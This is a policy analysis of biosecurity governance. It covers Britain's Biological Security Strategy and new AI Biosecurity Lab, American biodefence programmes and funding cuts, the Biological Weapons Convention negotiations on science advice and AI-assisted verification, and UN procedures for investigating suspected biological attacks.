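Britain published its Biological Security Strategy in 2023, which aims to make the country resilient to a wide range of biological threats by 2030. Its four parts are understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to threats. The government promised to set up a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office, audit the country's ability to trace biological attacks and lead work on the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines, drugs and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

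In the July 2026 progress report, the UK government claims progress on all 15 of the strategy's intended outcomes and says it is on track to meet its medium-term commitments by 2028. The government is marking its own work, but it gives enough figures to check some of the claims:

- It had promised to expand rapid metagenomic testing of patients with severe respiratory illness from 10 NHS trusts to as many as 30. It reached 18 sites. Diagnosis took seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests.
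- A sewage monitoring system covered 31 sites and tested for 12 priority pathogens.
- A new testing laboratory, once fully running, should be able to process 13,000 samples in eight hours.
- A network of laboratories that trace biological attacks deployed its first shared software. The government expects to declare an initial operating capability in 2027, four years after it promised the audit.

The hospital programme is the most convincing of these because it helps patients every day, which gives it a reason to keep running between outbreaks. But its national data platform was receiving results from only eight large hospital sites, so a new pathogen could spread elsewhere for some time before anyone sequenced it. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called for sewage monitoring at airports, where a new pathogen may first enter the country. The government now plans to pilot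 air sampling in crowded places and wider sewage sampling, including at transport sites.

Most of the large sums are for buildings and general health protection. The government has announced £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, including £1 billion for the animal health site at Weybridge and £580 million for a defence laboratory at Porton Down. A pandemic strategy from March 2026 has about £1 billion in funding, part of which will pay for vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. Funding for new ideas is much smaller. UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats* announced a competition worth up to £2 million in total, covering detection, medicines and non-drug protective systems.

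In autumn 2025 the government also ran Exercise Pegasus, which it calls the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Thousands of people, from ministers to emergency crews, responded to a fictional virus whose details the organisers had kept secret. The government plans to publish the findings in winter 2026. They should be a better guide to readiness than a list of completed tasks, provided they include the failures.

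### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In late October 2026 the government added a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which links its health, animal health and defence laboratories with industry and a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures on top of the lab's £100 million of public money, for a total of £165 million. It is unclear whether any of this comes from the £115 million that the government had announced by July for defences against AI threats, including work on biosecurity.

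The lab will start with two defensive tasks, detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to the government description carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Its wider mission also includes prevention. Testing models for dangerous abilities remains the main job of UK AISI, which received an extra £120 million in the same package.

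OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million between them, almost all of it in kind. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical help. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and the British company Basecamp Research will share its biological AI models.

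The promised credits are worth less to the lab than the same amount in cash because they buy only the donor's product. The lab cannot use them to pay virologists, buy sequencing machines or run a clinical trial, which are the slower and scarcer parts of the work. The credits may also cost the companies much less than their stated value. Still, access to the strongest models could be useful, especially if the companies let the lab's scientists ask questions that the public filters block.

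The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. The two companies account for up to two-thirds of the announced £300 million, and both sell models that may increase the risk the lab is meant to reduce. The lab's researchers might have to report that a donor's model had helped someone plan an attack, or that a rival's model or a cheap conventional method detected outbreaks better. Either finding could embarrass a company whose tools they rely on. The companies also gain a reputation for public service while governments are deciding how strictly to regulate them. Staff move between government and the companies as well. The Anthropic executive who praises the lab in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) is Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. None of this shows that anyone has acted improperly.

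The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee from universities, industry and charities, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The government has not yet given details of the committee. It could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing the companies' agreements, keeping their employees out of decisions about their own products, and guaranteeing the lab's right to publish without a donor's approval. Raising money from philanthropists, as planned, would also help if it made the lab less dependent on two firms.

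Reid sees the lab as part of a broader British approach of creating institutions outside existing departments to study and use AI. Such an organisation can usually hire specialists faster than a ministry can. But it cannot order a hospital to send samples or a regulator to approve a vaccine, so its discoveries will help in an outbreak only if health agencies have the staff and money to use them.

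### American programmes and cuts

The United States has larger and older biodefence programmes than Britain, but they do not form one system. BioWatch, which dates from 2003, uses about 600 air samplers in more than 30 jurisdictions to look for biological attacks. Staff must take samples to a laboratory, and results can take 12 to 36 hours. The tests detect only known agents, and BioWatch played no part in detecting COVID-19. The national sewage monitoring system cost about $500 million between 2021 and 2024 and covers 42% to 47% of the population. Congress paid for it with emergency money and has never given it a permanent budget.

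In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health. About $8.9 billion of this was for grants supporting disease monitoring, outbreak detection and laboratory testing. While the case continues, a federal court has ordered the government to restore the money to the 23 states that sued and to the District of Columbia. In the other states, much of the work has lost some or all of its funding. Health departments reported losing staff who tracked influenza and COVID-19, handled electronic laboratory reports and responded to outbreaks.

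The cuts to monitoring alone were about 66 times the public funding for Britain's new lab. AI cannot make up for losses of this kind, because software that looks for unusual patterns needs the reports and samples those workers collected. The United States has also withdrawn from the World Health Organization and recalled health staff posted abroad. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that these moves make foreign samples and data harder to get, which weakens early warning and attribution.

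The Department of Defense has become the main centre of work on deterring biological attacks. Its chemical and biological defence programme develops vaccines and treatments using methods that it can adapt to new threats, and arranges manufacturing and regulatory steps in advance. The Belfer group considers this approach a model for civilian agencies. But the department designed the programme for military needs, and in a war its laboratories and transport might not be available to civilians. In 2026, the department's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest with $180,000 in prizes for software that traces engineered pathogens.

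The Genesis Mission, the government's largest science programme, directs the Department of Energy to build shared computing and AI models for research. President Trump launched it in November 2025. One of its 26 challenges is to use AI to speed up biological manufacturing, which could help to produce vaccines. However, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no challenge devoted to biological threats and recommend adding one.

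### What researchers want governments to fund

The Belfer group mostly asks for steady funding and advance arrangements rather than new inventions. For detection, it asks Congress to create a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, which would fund monitoring through five- to ten-year contracts and automatically release extra money when an outbreak passed a set threshold. Every sewage monitoring site would use metagenomic sequencing within five years, and private laboratories would provide next-day sequencing for priority pathogens at sites covering 80% of the population. The group also wants binding privacy rules, including the removal of human DNA from the data and a ban on police use without a specific law. It argues that towns may refuse to take part without such rules.

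For attribution, the group would turn FELIX, a US intelligence research programme, into a permanent service. FELIX developed ways to detect engineered DNA and match it to laboratories. The service would need a reference library of the methods used in laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. It would also need agreed rules for sharing samples, because the police want to preserve them as evidence while doctors want to distribute them quickly to develop treatments. Some of this work is cheap by the standards of biodefence. Britain has commissioned £1.5 million of research on attribution, which has already produced new ways to tell whether an organism was grown in a laboratory.

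The most expensive request is probably a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories for an emergency. Its model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which American airlines promise aircraft to the military in return for regular government business. Since 1951 the military has called on the fleet three times, most recently for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. In the biological version, the government might invest in a factory and reserve about 10% of its capacity. The company would otherwise use the factory for ordinary products, which would keep the equipment running and the staff in practice.

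Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give no price for this reserve or for most of their other proposals, which makes it hard for Congress to choose among them. As a rough comparison, airlines participating in the airline scheme received between $737 million and $2.1 billion a year in government contracts from 2020 to 2024, but that money also paid for flights the government needed anyway. The government would make fewer routine purchases from a biological reserve, so more of the reserve's cost would be for readiness alone.

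The group also wants major hospitals to keep permanent teams and contracts for clinical trials. This is a good use of money even if AI progresses quickly, because if AI produces ten promising drugs in a week, doctors will need more trial capacity to find out which work.

### Whether defence can keep pace

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call the current situation "offense-dominant". Because a pathogen copies itself, an attacker may need to release very little of it. A defender has to protect people everywhere and often starts only after the attack. AI and cheaper DNA synthesis could widen the attacker's advantage by making more agents available to more people. They still argue that strong defences are possible, because the AI models, laboratories and factories that support innovation can also support a response.

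Suppose officials discover an outbreak when 100 people have caught a new virus, and the total doubles every three days. In 100 days it would double 33 times, producing far more cases than there are people on Earth. A real epidemic would slow as it ran out of people to infect, but a vaccine that took 100 days would arrive too late for most people. If masks, testing and isolation stretched the doubling time to 20 days, the total after 100 days would be 3,200. If manufacturing the vaccine then took another 100 days and the virus kept spreading at the same rate, the total would reach about 102,000.

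A defence that relies on designing a cure after an attack will probably be too slow to stop a fast-spreading virus, however good the AI is. Defence has a much better chance if equipment that works against almost any agent slows the spread while scientists develop a specific remedy. This favours spending on masks, testing and monitoring before an outbreak, although these are less novel than AI-designed vaccines. This approach also depends on people's willingness to wear masks and stay at home, which funding can't guarantee.

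Attackers also face physical barriers and may not know whether a new agent will spread among people, whereas defenders can test a vaccine openly, with thousands of volunteers and help from other countries. "Offence-dominant" therefore fairly describes what happens once a contagious agent is spreading, but not how likely an attacker is to get that far.

Toxins are not contagious, so the number of victims does not keep doubling after an attack. A vaccine developed afterwards would be of little use to people already poisoned, who need a quick diagnosis, antidotes where they exist, and intensive care. Governments should therefore measure how long a hospital takes to identify an unusual poisoning and how many patients it can treat at once, as well as how fast they can produce a vaccine. Britain could collect the hospital figures during the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear exercise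 it plans to hold within the next year to test its health system.

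## Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is meant to keep states from making biological weapons and to require them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. Since 2023, diplomats have been negotiating how to give the treaty scientific advisers, more money and some way of checking whether members comply. They had hoped to finish in 2025. Their last session before the deadline runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva.

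### What the treaty already covers

Under Article I, member states may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Its drafters named no diseases or technologies, so the ban covers a virus designed with an AI tool as well as anthrax.

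Specialists call this approach the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from the negotiations, explains that the criterion extends the ban to undiscovered pathogens and toxins. The drawback is that compliance depends on purpose, so an inspector who finds a fermenter and a dangerous bacterium learns little until somebody explains what they are for.

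Software is a harder case because neither an AI model nor a computer file containing a genome is an agent or a weapon. A government that used a model to design a weapon would presumably be developing one, which Article I prohibits. But a university that published the same model for medical research would probably not be involved in any breach, even if someone later misused it.

Because the treaty binds private laboratories and individuals only through national law, Article IV obliges each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. Rules on DNA orders are one such measure, but the article does not list any, so a state with no rules on synthetic DNA or AI is not clearly in breach. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) adds that some members have never found parliamentary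 time to pass a law and that others have one but cannot afford to enforce it.

Articles V and VI deal with suspected violations. Article V commits members to consult each other and cooperate in solving problems. Under procedures agreed later, any member can call a formal meeting. Cuba called one in 1997 and Russia called one in 2022, both to accuse the United States, and neither meeting resolved the accusations. Article VI lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, which can start an investigation.

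### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC has 189 parties. Kiribati became the latest in May 2025, which left eight states outside the convention. These include Israel, Egypt and Syria, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

The Biological Weapons Convention is a nearly universal ban, but its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has only four posts. The unit's officials estimated in 2025 that a proposed series of meetings would cost about $600,000 a year. CBW Events put this at roughly 30% of the treaty's annual budget, implying a total of about $2 million. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation of around 500 people that can inspect factories and oversee the destruction of stocks.

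The difference is partly technical. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare the amount of material entering a plant with the amount leaving it. This method works badly for living things, which reproduce and die. A laboratory could destroy its stock of a bacterium before a visit and later regrow it from a tiny sample.

The politics have been at least as difficult. In 1993, government experts identified 21 possible verification measures, some on site and some at a distance, and found that some would strengthen the treaty. Negotiators then worked for years on a legally binding protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and company secrets. Other delegations wanted to continue, but the talks stopped because they required consensus. CBW Events points out that BWC members have not thoroughly examined the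 science of verification since the 1993 study. Cheap DNA sequencing and biological AI tools have arrived since then.

The only formal transparency tool is a yearly declaration, called a confidence-building measure, in which a state describes matters such as its high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. By 9 December 2025, the secretariat had received 117 declarations for that year, a sixth consecutive record, but only about 62% of members had submitted one. States disagree about whether they must submit declarations, and nobody checks the contents. A state may have an innocent reason for not submitting one. Bhutan told the other delegations that small states mostly lack the resources rather than the will to compile one.

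### The Working Group's plan

The convention's 2022 Review Conference set up a working group to break the deadlock. Its mandate covers "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", according to United Nations (2026). The group had 60 days of substantive talks over four years to cover seven topics. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists them as cooperation, science, transparency, verification, national implementation, help for states that come under attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances.

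The group's draft report would create separate mechanisms for scientific advice and international cooperation, and a further working group on compliance and verification. A Review Conference or a special conference would have to approve all of this before any of it could start.

#### Scientific advice

The proposed mechanism for reviewing new science matters most for AI. At present, such a review is guaranteed only at Review Conferences, held about every five years. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after the 2022 conference opened. Researchers have since used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, and the next conference is not until 2027.

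Under the draft, experts from any member state could join a Review Group, which would report to member states every year. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 specialists, acting as individuals rather than for their governments, would do more of the detailed work. Temporary groups could study particular subjects. They would normally meet with 60 days' notice, or less if their members agree, so a temporary group on biological AI tools could produce advice within months.

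One government might still be able to block a study of AI. In February 2026, delegates were considering a written procedure under which a temporary group, such as one to study AI, would go ahead unless someone objected. They also disagreed about whether the experts' reports would need consensus. Many of those who wanted consensus would accept a report that set out both sides of a disagreement. This is a sensible compromise, because a text that every expert had to endorse would be vaguest on the most contested questions.

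The text may never mention AI, because several delegates who discussed science in August 2025 wanted it to be "technology-agnostic" so that it would not go out of date. The treaty itself has lasted well because it is not tied to particular technologies. A bigger problem is the boundary between biology and chemistry. In December 2025 Iran argued that biological developments with a significant chemical aspect belong under the Chemical Weapons Convention. CBW Events warns that if members of that convention in turn assigned such work to the Biological Weapons Convention, neither treaty would cover it. AI-designed toxins would be an obvious example, because toxins are poisonous chemicals that living things make.

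Few of the diplomats designing the mechanism have experience of scientific advice. Many diplomats attended workshops on the subject before the 2022 conference, but most have since moved to other posts, and perhaps only a handful remained by February 2026. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has tried to fill the gap by convening dialogues on subjects from scientific advice to practical tools, which Lopez Conte (2026) describes in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*.

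In UNIDIR's other recent contribution, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published on 25 November, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks, agriculture and materiel (equipment and supplies), which some microbes can damage. Article I already covers these, because it does not specify who or what the victim has to be. But many of the AI tests and safeguards that governments rely on were built around human disease, and a scientific committee made up mostly of medical virologists could easily overlook agriculture and materiel too.

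#### Cooperation

Article X promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology. Many poorer countries regard this as what they get in return for joining the treaty, and members are unlikely to adopt either mechanism without the other. The cooperation mechanism would have an advisory group of all members, a smaller steering group and a fund for projects such as training and laboratories.

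The mechanism could also help with AI-enabled misuse, for instance by paying for disease monitoring or legal advice in countries with no rules on dangerous research. CBW Events proposes judging it by whether it attracts new money, since it would achieve little by relabelling projects that donors would have funded anyway. By that measure, the dispute over who may donate is worrying. In August 2026 the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute separately if the EU, which is not a party to the treaty, could not give money. Only the United States objected to donors from outside the membership, and it did not make its reasons clear.

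#### Verification

The proposed group on compliance and verification would be open to all members and might meet for 20 days a year. It would study possible measures, including their cost and legal form, but would not carry out inspections. Most states that discussed methods in 2025 agreed that verification would begin with each government collecting data and declaring them to an international body, which would evaluate them. They agreed much less about what should happen next, and some objected to any use of "open sources", a broad term that can include scientific papers and commercial satellite images.

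### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was unexpected because the United States had ended talks on a verification protocol about 25 years earlier. Trump did not explain what the system would check, who would run it or what would happen if it found a possible violation.

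Supporters of the treaty disagreed about how much that mattered. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the parties to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. In a statement prepared for a General Assembly committee that October, Lentzos (2025), a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, welcomed the renewed attention as an opportunity to modernise the treaty. She added that any system would have to reinforce confidence and cooperation between states.

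The United States gave its fullest account of its proposal so far at an event in Geneva on 15 December 2025 with Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), claims that AI and other new technologies have "the potential to contribute" to implementing, verifying and enforcing the treaty. Its first discussion question is what exactly AI is. CBW Events took DiNanno's attendance as a sign of high-level interest, but noted that many aspects of the proposal remained unresolved.

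*A very thin gruel indeed*, a commentary on the disarmament blog The Trench, is less generous, arguing that a real initiative would have come with concept notes, a working paper or at least an official statement explaining the idea. That criticism still holds, as no detailed American proposal appears to have followed. When the Working Group met in August 2026, the only working paper submitted by the opening was an Iranian one about attacks on medical and biological facilities. Fluegel's advice made sense in 2025, when states could still shape a vague idea, but it is harder to follow a year later because they have no American text to amend.

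### What AI could check

Software is good at reading large amounts of material and noticing what does not fit. Four kinds of evidence are the most obvious candidates.

| Evidence | What AI could look for | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly declarations | Contradictions between years, or between a declaration and other records | Whether an omission is a mistake, or what an undeclared laboratory does |
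| Scientific publications | Work that does not match declared activities, or a group that suddenly stops publishing | What scientists do in secret |
| Trade data | Purchases out of proportion to any declared need | The buyer's purpose, or goods made at home |
| Satellite images | New buildings, unusual security or changes in activity | What happens inside an ordinary-looking building |

Declarations are the easiest place to start. Software could compare several years of declarations in different languages and draft questions for each government. Researchers could test this without waiting for a treaty, because some governments publish their declarations. Even if every state were honest, the comparison would be useful for finding errors and showing which countries need help with the forms.

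Trade data helped UN inspectors expose Iraq's biological weapons programme in the 1990s. They learned that the country had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture for culturing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. This discrepancy helped force Iraq to admit to the programme in 1995. AI might spot such a discrepancy sooner, but the inspectors could also enter buildings, demand documents and question officials. The Security Council had given them those powers after the Gulf War, and the BWC gives nobody comparable ones.

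### False alarms, access and trust

Violations are presumably rare, so even an accurate system for detecting them would mostly flag innocent facilities. Suppose the world had 10,000 relevant facilities and ten of them were breaking the treaty. A system that caught 90% of violators and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag nine violators and about 100 innocent facilities, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

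Someone would then have to investigate all 109 cases. If each took two people one week, the work would take 218 weeks of staff time, more than the treaty's four officials could supply in a year even if they did nothing else. They would also have no right to visit the sites. Analysts could rule out some cases without a visit, but the dangerous ones would be the hardest to resolve that way.

The system would also misread countries with busy, open scientific communities more often, because they produce more papers, purchases and declarations. A secretive state would give it less data to analyse. Once governments knew which data the system used, a violator could publish reassuring papers and buy equipment through an ordinary vaccine company. The Soviet Union hid much of its weapons programme behind civilian institutes for years after joining the treaty.

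CBW Events raises the questions of whether a shared AI system could be trained on classified information without the risk of leaks, and whether states would trust a system that could not show how it reached its conclusions. Trust would also depend on whose system it was. Russia would have little reason to accept an accusation based on an American model's output, and the United States would have little reason to accept one based on a Chinese model's.

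States could reduce this problem by using AI only to find leads, which human analysts would then check against evidence that every member could see. Several governments could also run their own software on the same declarations and compare the results. Relying on shared evidence would exclude secret intelligence, which is probably the most likely source of evidence about a hidden programme. The system would therefore be more trusted but less able to detect hidden programmes, at least until states agreed to let inspectors follow up its findings.

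### The argument over a binding protocol

Only a legal obligation would reliably open a suspected laboratory to inspectors, and states disagree about whether to create one. China is in favour, and in a November 2025 policy paper it called for "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism". During the February 2026 session, some delegations argued that no effective verification system is voluntary. This is their best point, because a state with something to hide could decline a voluntary visit.

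Others wanted to keep both possibilities open. They accepted that an effective system would need binding rules at its core, but thought that voluntary measures could reinforce them. Some voluntary measures might also start much sooner. Delegates at the December 2025 session estimated that a new treaty body would take a decade or more to set up, even if talks on a legal instrument began at once. In the meantime, governments could learn which methods work by inviting each other on practice visits, as some suggested in 2025.

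The United States has been wary of the phrase "legally-binding", and raised questions about it again in August 2026. It also proposed limiting the new group's work to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Some states want verification to cover Article X as well, so that they can check whether richer members share technology as promised. Others pointed out that the US proposal would leave out other prohibitions, such as Article III's ban on helping anyone else get biological weapons. That omission would matter for AI, since a state could assist another's weapons programme by giving it a specialised model or data.

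A binding protocol could still miss a small laboratory, and a clean inspection report might give false reassurance. Drug companies also have trade secrets to protect. But the American position is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech, because an AI system that everyone can trust needs reliable data from every state, and voluntary declarations do not provide that.

### How one state can stop the others

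The Working Group decides by consensus, which in diplomacy means that nobody objects, even if nobody is happy with the text. A single objection can therefore block a text that nearly everyone supports.

In December 2025 the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, adopted a Canadian suggestion to drop any amendment supported only by the delegation that proposed it. "Consensus here is not a veto," he told delegations. The method saves time on individual paragraphs, but agreed paragraphs remain provisional until the members accept the whole report, and a single member can still refuse.

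CBW Events names Russia and Iran as the two countries that have blocked consensus in recent years:

- Russia halted a plan in December 2024 for a special conference that would have adopted the science and cooperation mechanisms in 2025. Its objections to the role of observers also reduced the annual meetings of members in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to formalities.
- Iran used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences. It insists that all parts of the Working Group's mandate deserve equal treatment, and has repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation agreed with it.

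Their motives are hard to judge. Russia spoke more often than anyone else in December 2025, which could reflect close attention to the text or a wish to use up the time. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iranian and Russian ministers met a week before the August session and agreed to cooperate more in several forums, including the BWC.

Other obstacles remain. The United States has opposed language on equitable geographical and gender representation among the scientific experts. It now also opposes a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that it supported in 2022 and that China wants to keep. The oldest dispute is between much larger groups of importing and exporting countries. Importers, some of them under sanctions, want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for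 themselves whether a sale could contribute to a weapon. AI could worsen this dispute if exporters also begin to restrict biological models and data.

### The 2026 sessions

When the Working Group met in February 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on roughly 60% of the draft report, and by the end of the week on 75%. They settled the size of the Reporting Committee and agreed that members' regular contributions would pay for its experts. Verification, the role of the annual meetings and the use of consensus in the new bodies remained unresolved.

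Meyer opened the August session by pointing to reports that scientists had used AI to design new viruses, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and states' ability to govern them. He then asked delegates to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, but they objected to the first one and later to others. He closed the meeting early and told them to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

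The talks made more progress once he split the work among small groups, although some delegations had only one person and could not follow every group. By Friday delegates had agreed on the whole transparency section, the science mechanism's reporting schedule and almost all the remaining points about what the verification group would discuss. The compromise on the verification group borrowed wording from the prohibitions in Article I. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the transparency text.

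The secretariat calculated that delegates had accepted 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. This figure overstates how close they were to agreement, because it measures the share of words accepted and delegates had put off the most difficult passages. They still had to settle parts of the dispute over sanctions and exports, the cooperation fund, the powers of the annual meetings and the role of consensus in the new bodies. If every decision in the science mechanism needed consensus, a state could support the report in December and still obstruct the mechanism for years.

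### What depends on December

The Working Group has five days left. Members then hold their annual meeting on 14–16 December, where they are due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

If the group adopts its report, the conference could approve the new bodies, though delegates might reopen the text first. Under one plan, the science mechanism's chair would draw up a list of experts for the conference to appoint. But the mechanism would have no chair until the conference had created it, so states would need a special arrangement for the first round. Meyer has suggested looking for parts of the package that could begin immediately in 2027, so that members do not spend another five years preparing for the 2032 conference.

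Members would also have to pay more. CBW Events estimates that the first phase would cost two to three times the current budget, or about $4 million to $6 million a year. That is much less than the £100 million of public money for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, but many governments have a policy against increasing their contributions to international bodies, and some delegations already report difficulty getting the extra money approved.

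Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, fears that the whole process "risks imploding" if the talks fail. He told delegates in August that they could lose several years' work. Some have begun to talk privately about using the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. It bans the use of biological weapons, so it could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks and organising scientific advice on them, without the quarrel over Article X. But it would be a poor substitute for monitoring the development of AI-designed agents, because they would be developed long before anyone used a weapon.

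Even if states agree to the package, the treaty would have no inspectors for years. The verification group would start after the 2027 conference and would probably report to the 2032 conference, and states might begin negotiating a protocol only after that. The scientific advisers could start much earlier. For AI, they are the part of the package most worth saving, because they could tell governments which new abilities call for a change in national rules while states are still arguing over inspections.

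## The Security Council, the General Assembly and talks between governments

The Biological Weapons Convention will have no inspectors for years, so a government that suspects a biological attack has to take the matter to the main bodies of the United Nations. Governments that want new rules on AI have also begun to propose them there. The Security Council has only 15 members, but its decisions can bind every state. All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, which can recommend action but cannot order it. The Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, can send experts to investigate a suspected biological attack.

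### What Resolution 1540 requires

In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which the United States had proposed out of concern that terrorists might acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors (people and groups acting without a government's authority) to make, acquire or use such weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, financing and assistance. States must also control related materials through measures such as secure storage, border checks and export controls.

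These duties apply even to the eight states outside the BWC. Resolution 1540 was written in 2004 without AI models in mind, but its definition of related materials includes technology that could help someone design a biological weapon, as long as an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government could therefore bring a dangerous biological AI tool or dataset under the resolution by adding it to its own export control list, but it has no clear duty to control such tools if it leaves them off.

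The Council set up a committee of its own members to track what states do. With a small group of experts, the committee keeps a record of each country's laws and matches countries that need help with others that offer it. It doesn't investigate or prosecute anyone, and the Council does not appear to have punished a state simply for lacking the required laws. The committee's mandate runs until November 2032, with a full review due about halfway through. The committee could use that review to start asking governments whether they screen DNA orders and control biological AI tools. This would show which countries do neither, though it would not create new duties.

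### How the Secretary-General investigates

In 1987, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks, and the Security Council endorsed the arrangement the following year. Any member state can request an investigation. The Secretary-General has no standing team of inspectors, so he draws on lists of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated.

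Past investigations have concerned alleged chemical attacks, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work for a disease. Investigations can also be slow to start. In the most recent one, the Syrian government asked for an investigation in March 2013, but arguments over access kept the team out of the country until August. Three days after the team arrived, a much larger attack with the nerve agent sarin took place near Damascus, and the team reported on it in less than four weeks. The team had a mandate to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to name who was responsible.

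A biological attack would be harder to confirm than one with sarin, which leaves chemical traces and kills within minutes. The first victims of a virus fall ill days after the attack and may appear to be part of a natural outbreak.

### Following a suspected attack through the UN

Suppose in March 2027 hospitals report a cluster of severe pneumonia, and sequencing suggests somebody engineered the virus. Intelligence officials suspect a laboratory in a neighbouring country. They also think its staff used an AI model made by a company in a third country.

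The process could stall before anyone contacts the UN, because the government may miss the unusual sequence or keep quiet to protect trade. International health rules require the government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. The organisation can then help contain the disease, but it does not assign blame.

The government then asks the Secretary-General to investigate. His experts can visit the country's hospitals straight away because the government invited them. They cannot enter the suspected laboratory unless the neighbouring country agrees, and by the time it does, the staff may have destroyed the virus. If police had discovered the plot before the release, the government could not have used this procedure, since it covers only alleged use.

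Most of the evidence about AI would be in the company's records of the suspects' conversations with its model. The Secretary-General cannot make a company hand these over. Police would have to request them through the authorities of the third country, which can take months. If the suspects had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the company would have no records. So the UN's experts could confirm that an attack used an engineered virus and still be unable to tell whether AI had helped.

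Next, the government can complain to the Security Council under the BWC. The Council can order an investigation if at least nine members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes it. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. Few governments found the accusation credible, so the failed vote did little harm. But a permanent member could also veto an investigation into a well-founded complaint against itself or an ally.

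Even a successful investigation may not lead to a penalty. In 2015 the Council helped create a body to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. After it blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in 2017.

The General Assembly has no veto, so it could still condemn the attack or recommend sanctions. It could also collect evidence for later trials, as it decided to do for Syria in 2016. None of this would oblige the neighbouring country to open its laboratory. The strongest response might come from individual governments that imposed their own sanctions after comparing intelligence.

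### The Council's briefing of 23 September 2026

Governments would do better to prevent such an attack, and prevention was part of the subject when France brought the heads of three AI companies before the Security Council in 2026. The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Hate speech and disinformation featured prominently in the first meeting, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* that the 2026 briefing was the first to concentrate on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

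Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke by video. He described two main risks, the misuse of models, for example by bioterrorists, and the loss of human control over them. Both, he argued, were serious enough for the Security Council and should not be left to economic or technology ministries. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he made three suggestions:

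- Agree on "narrow" measures that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
- Build systems for evaluating models that keep pace with AI development.
- Set common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to have a way to report serious safety incidents to one another. For biology, these requests could matter more than the ban. A common test would let a government in Nairobi or Jakarta interpret a company's claim that its model gives novices no dangerous help. At present, each company sets its own thresholds for that claim.

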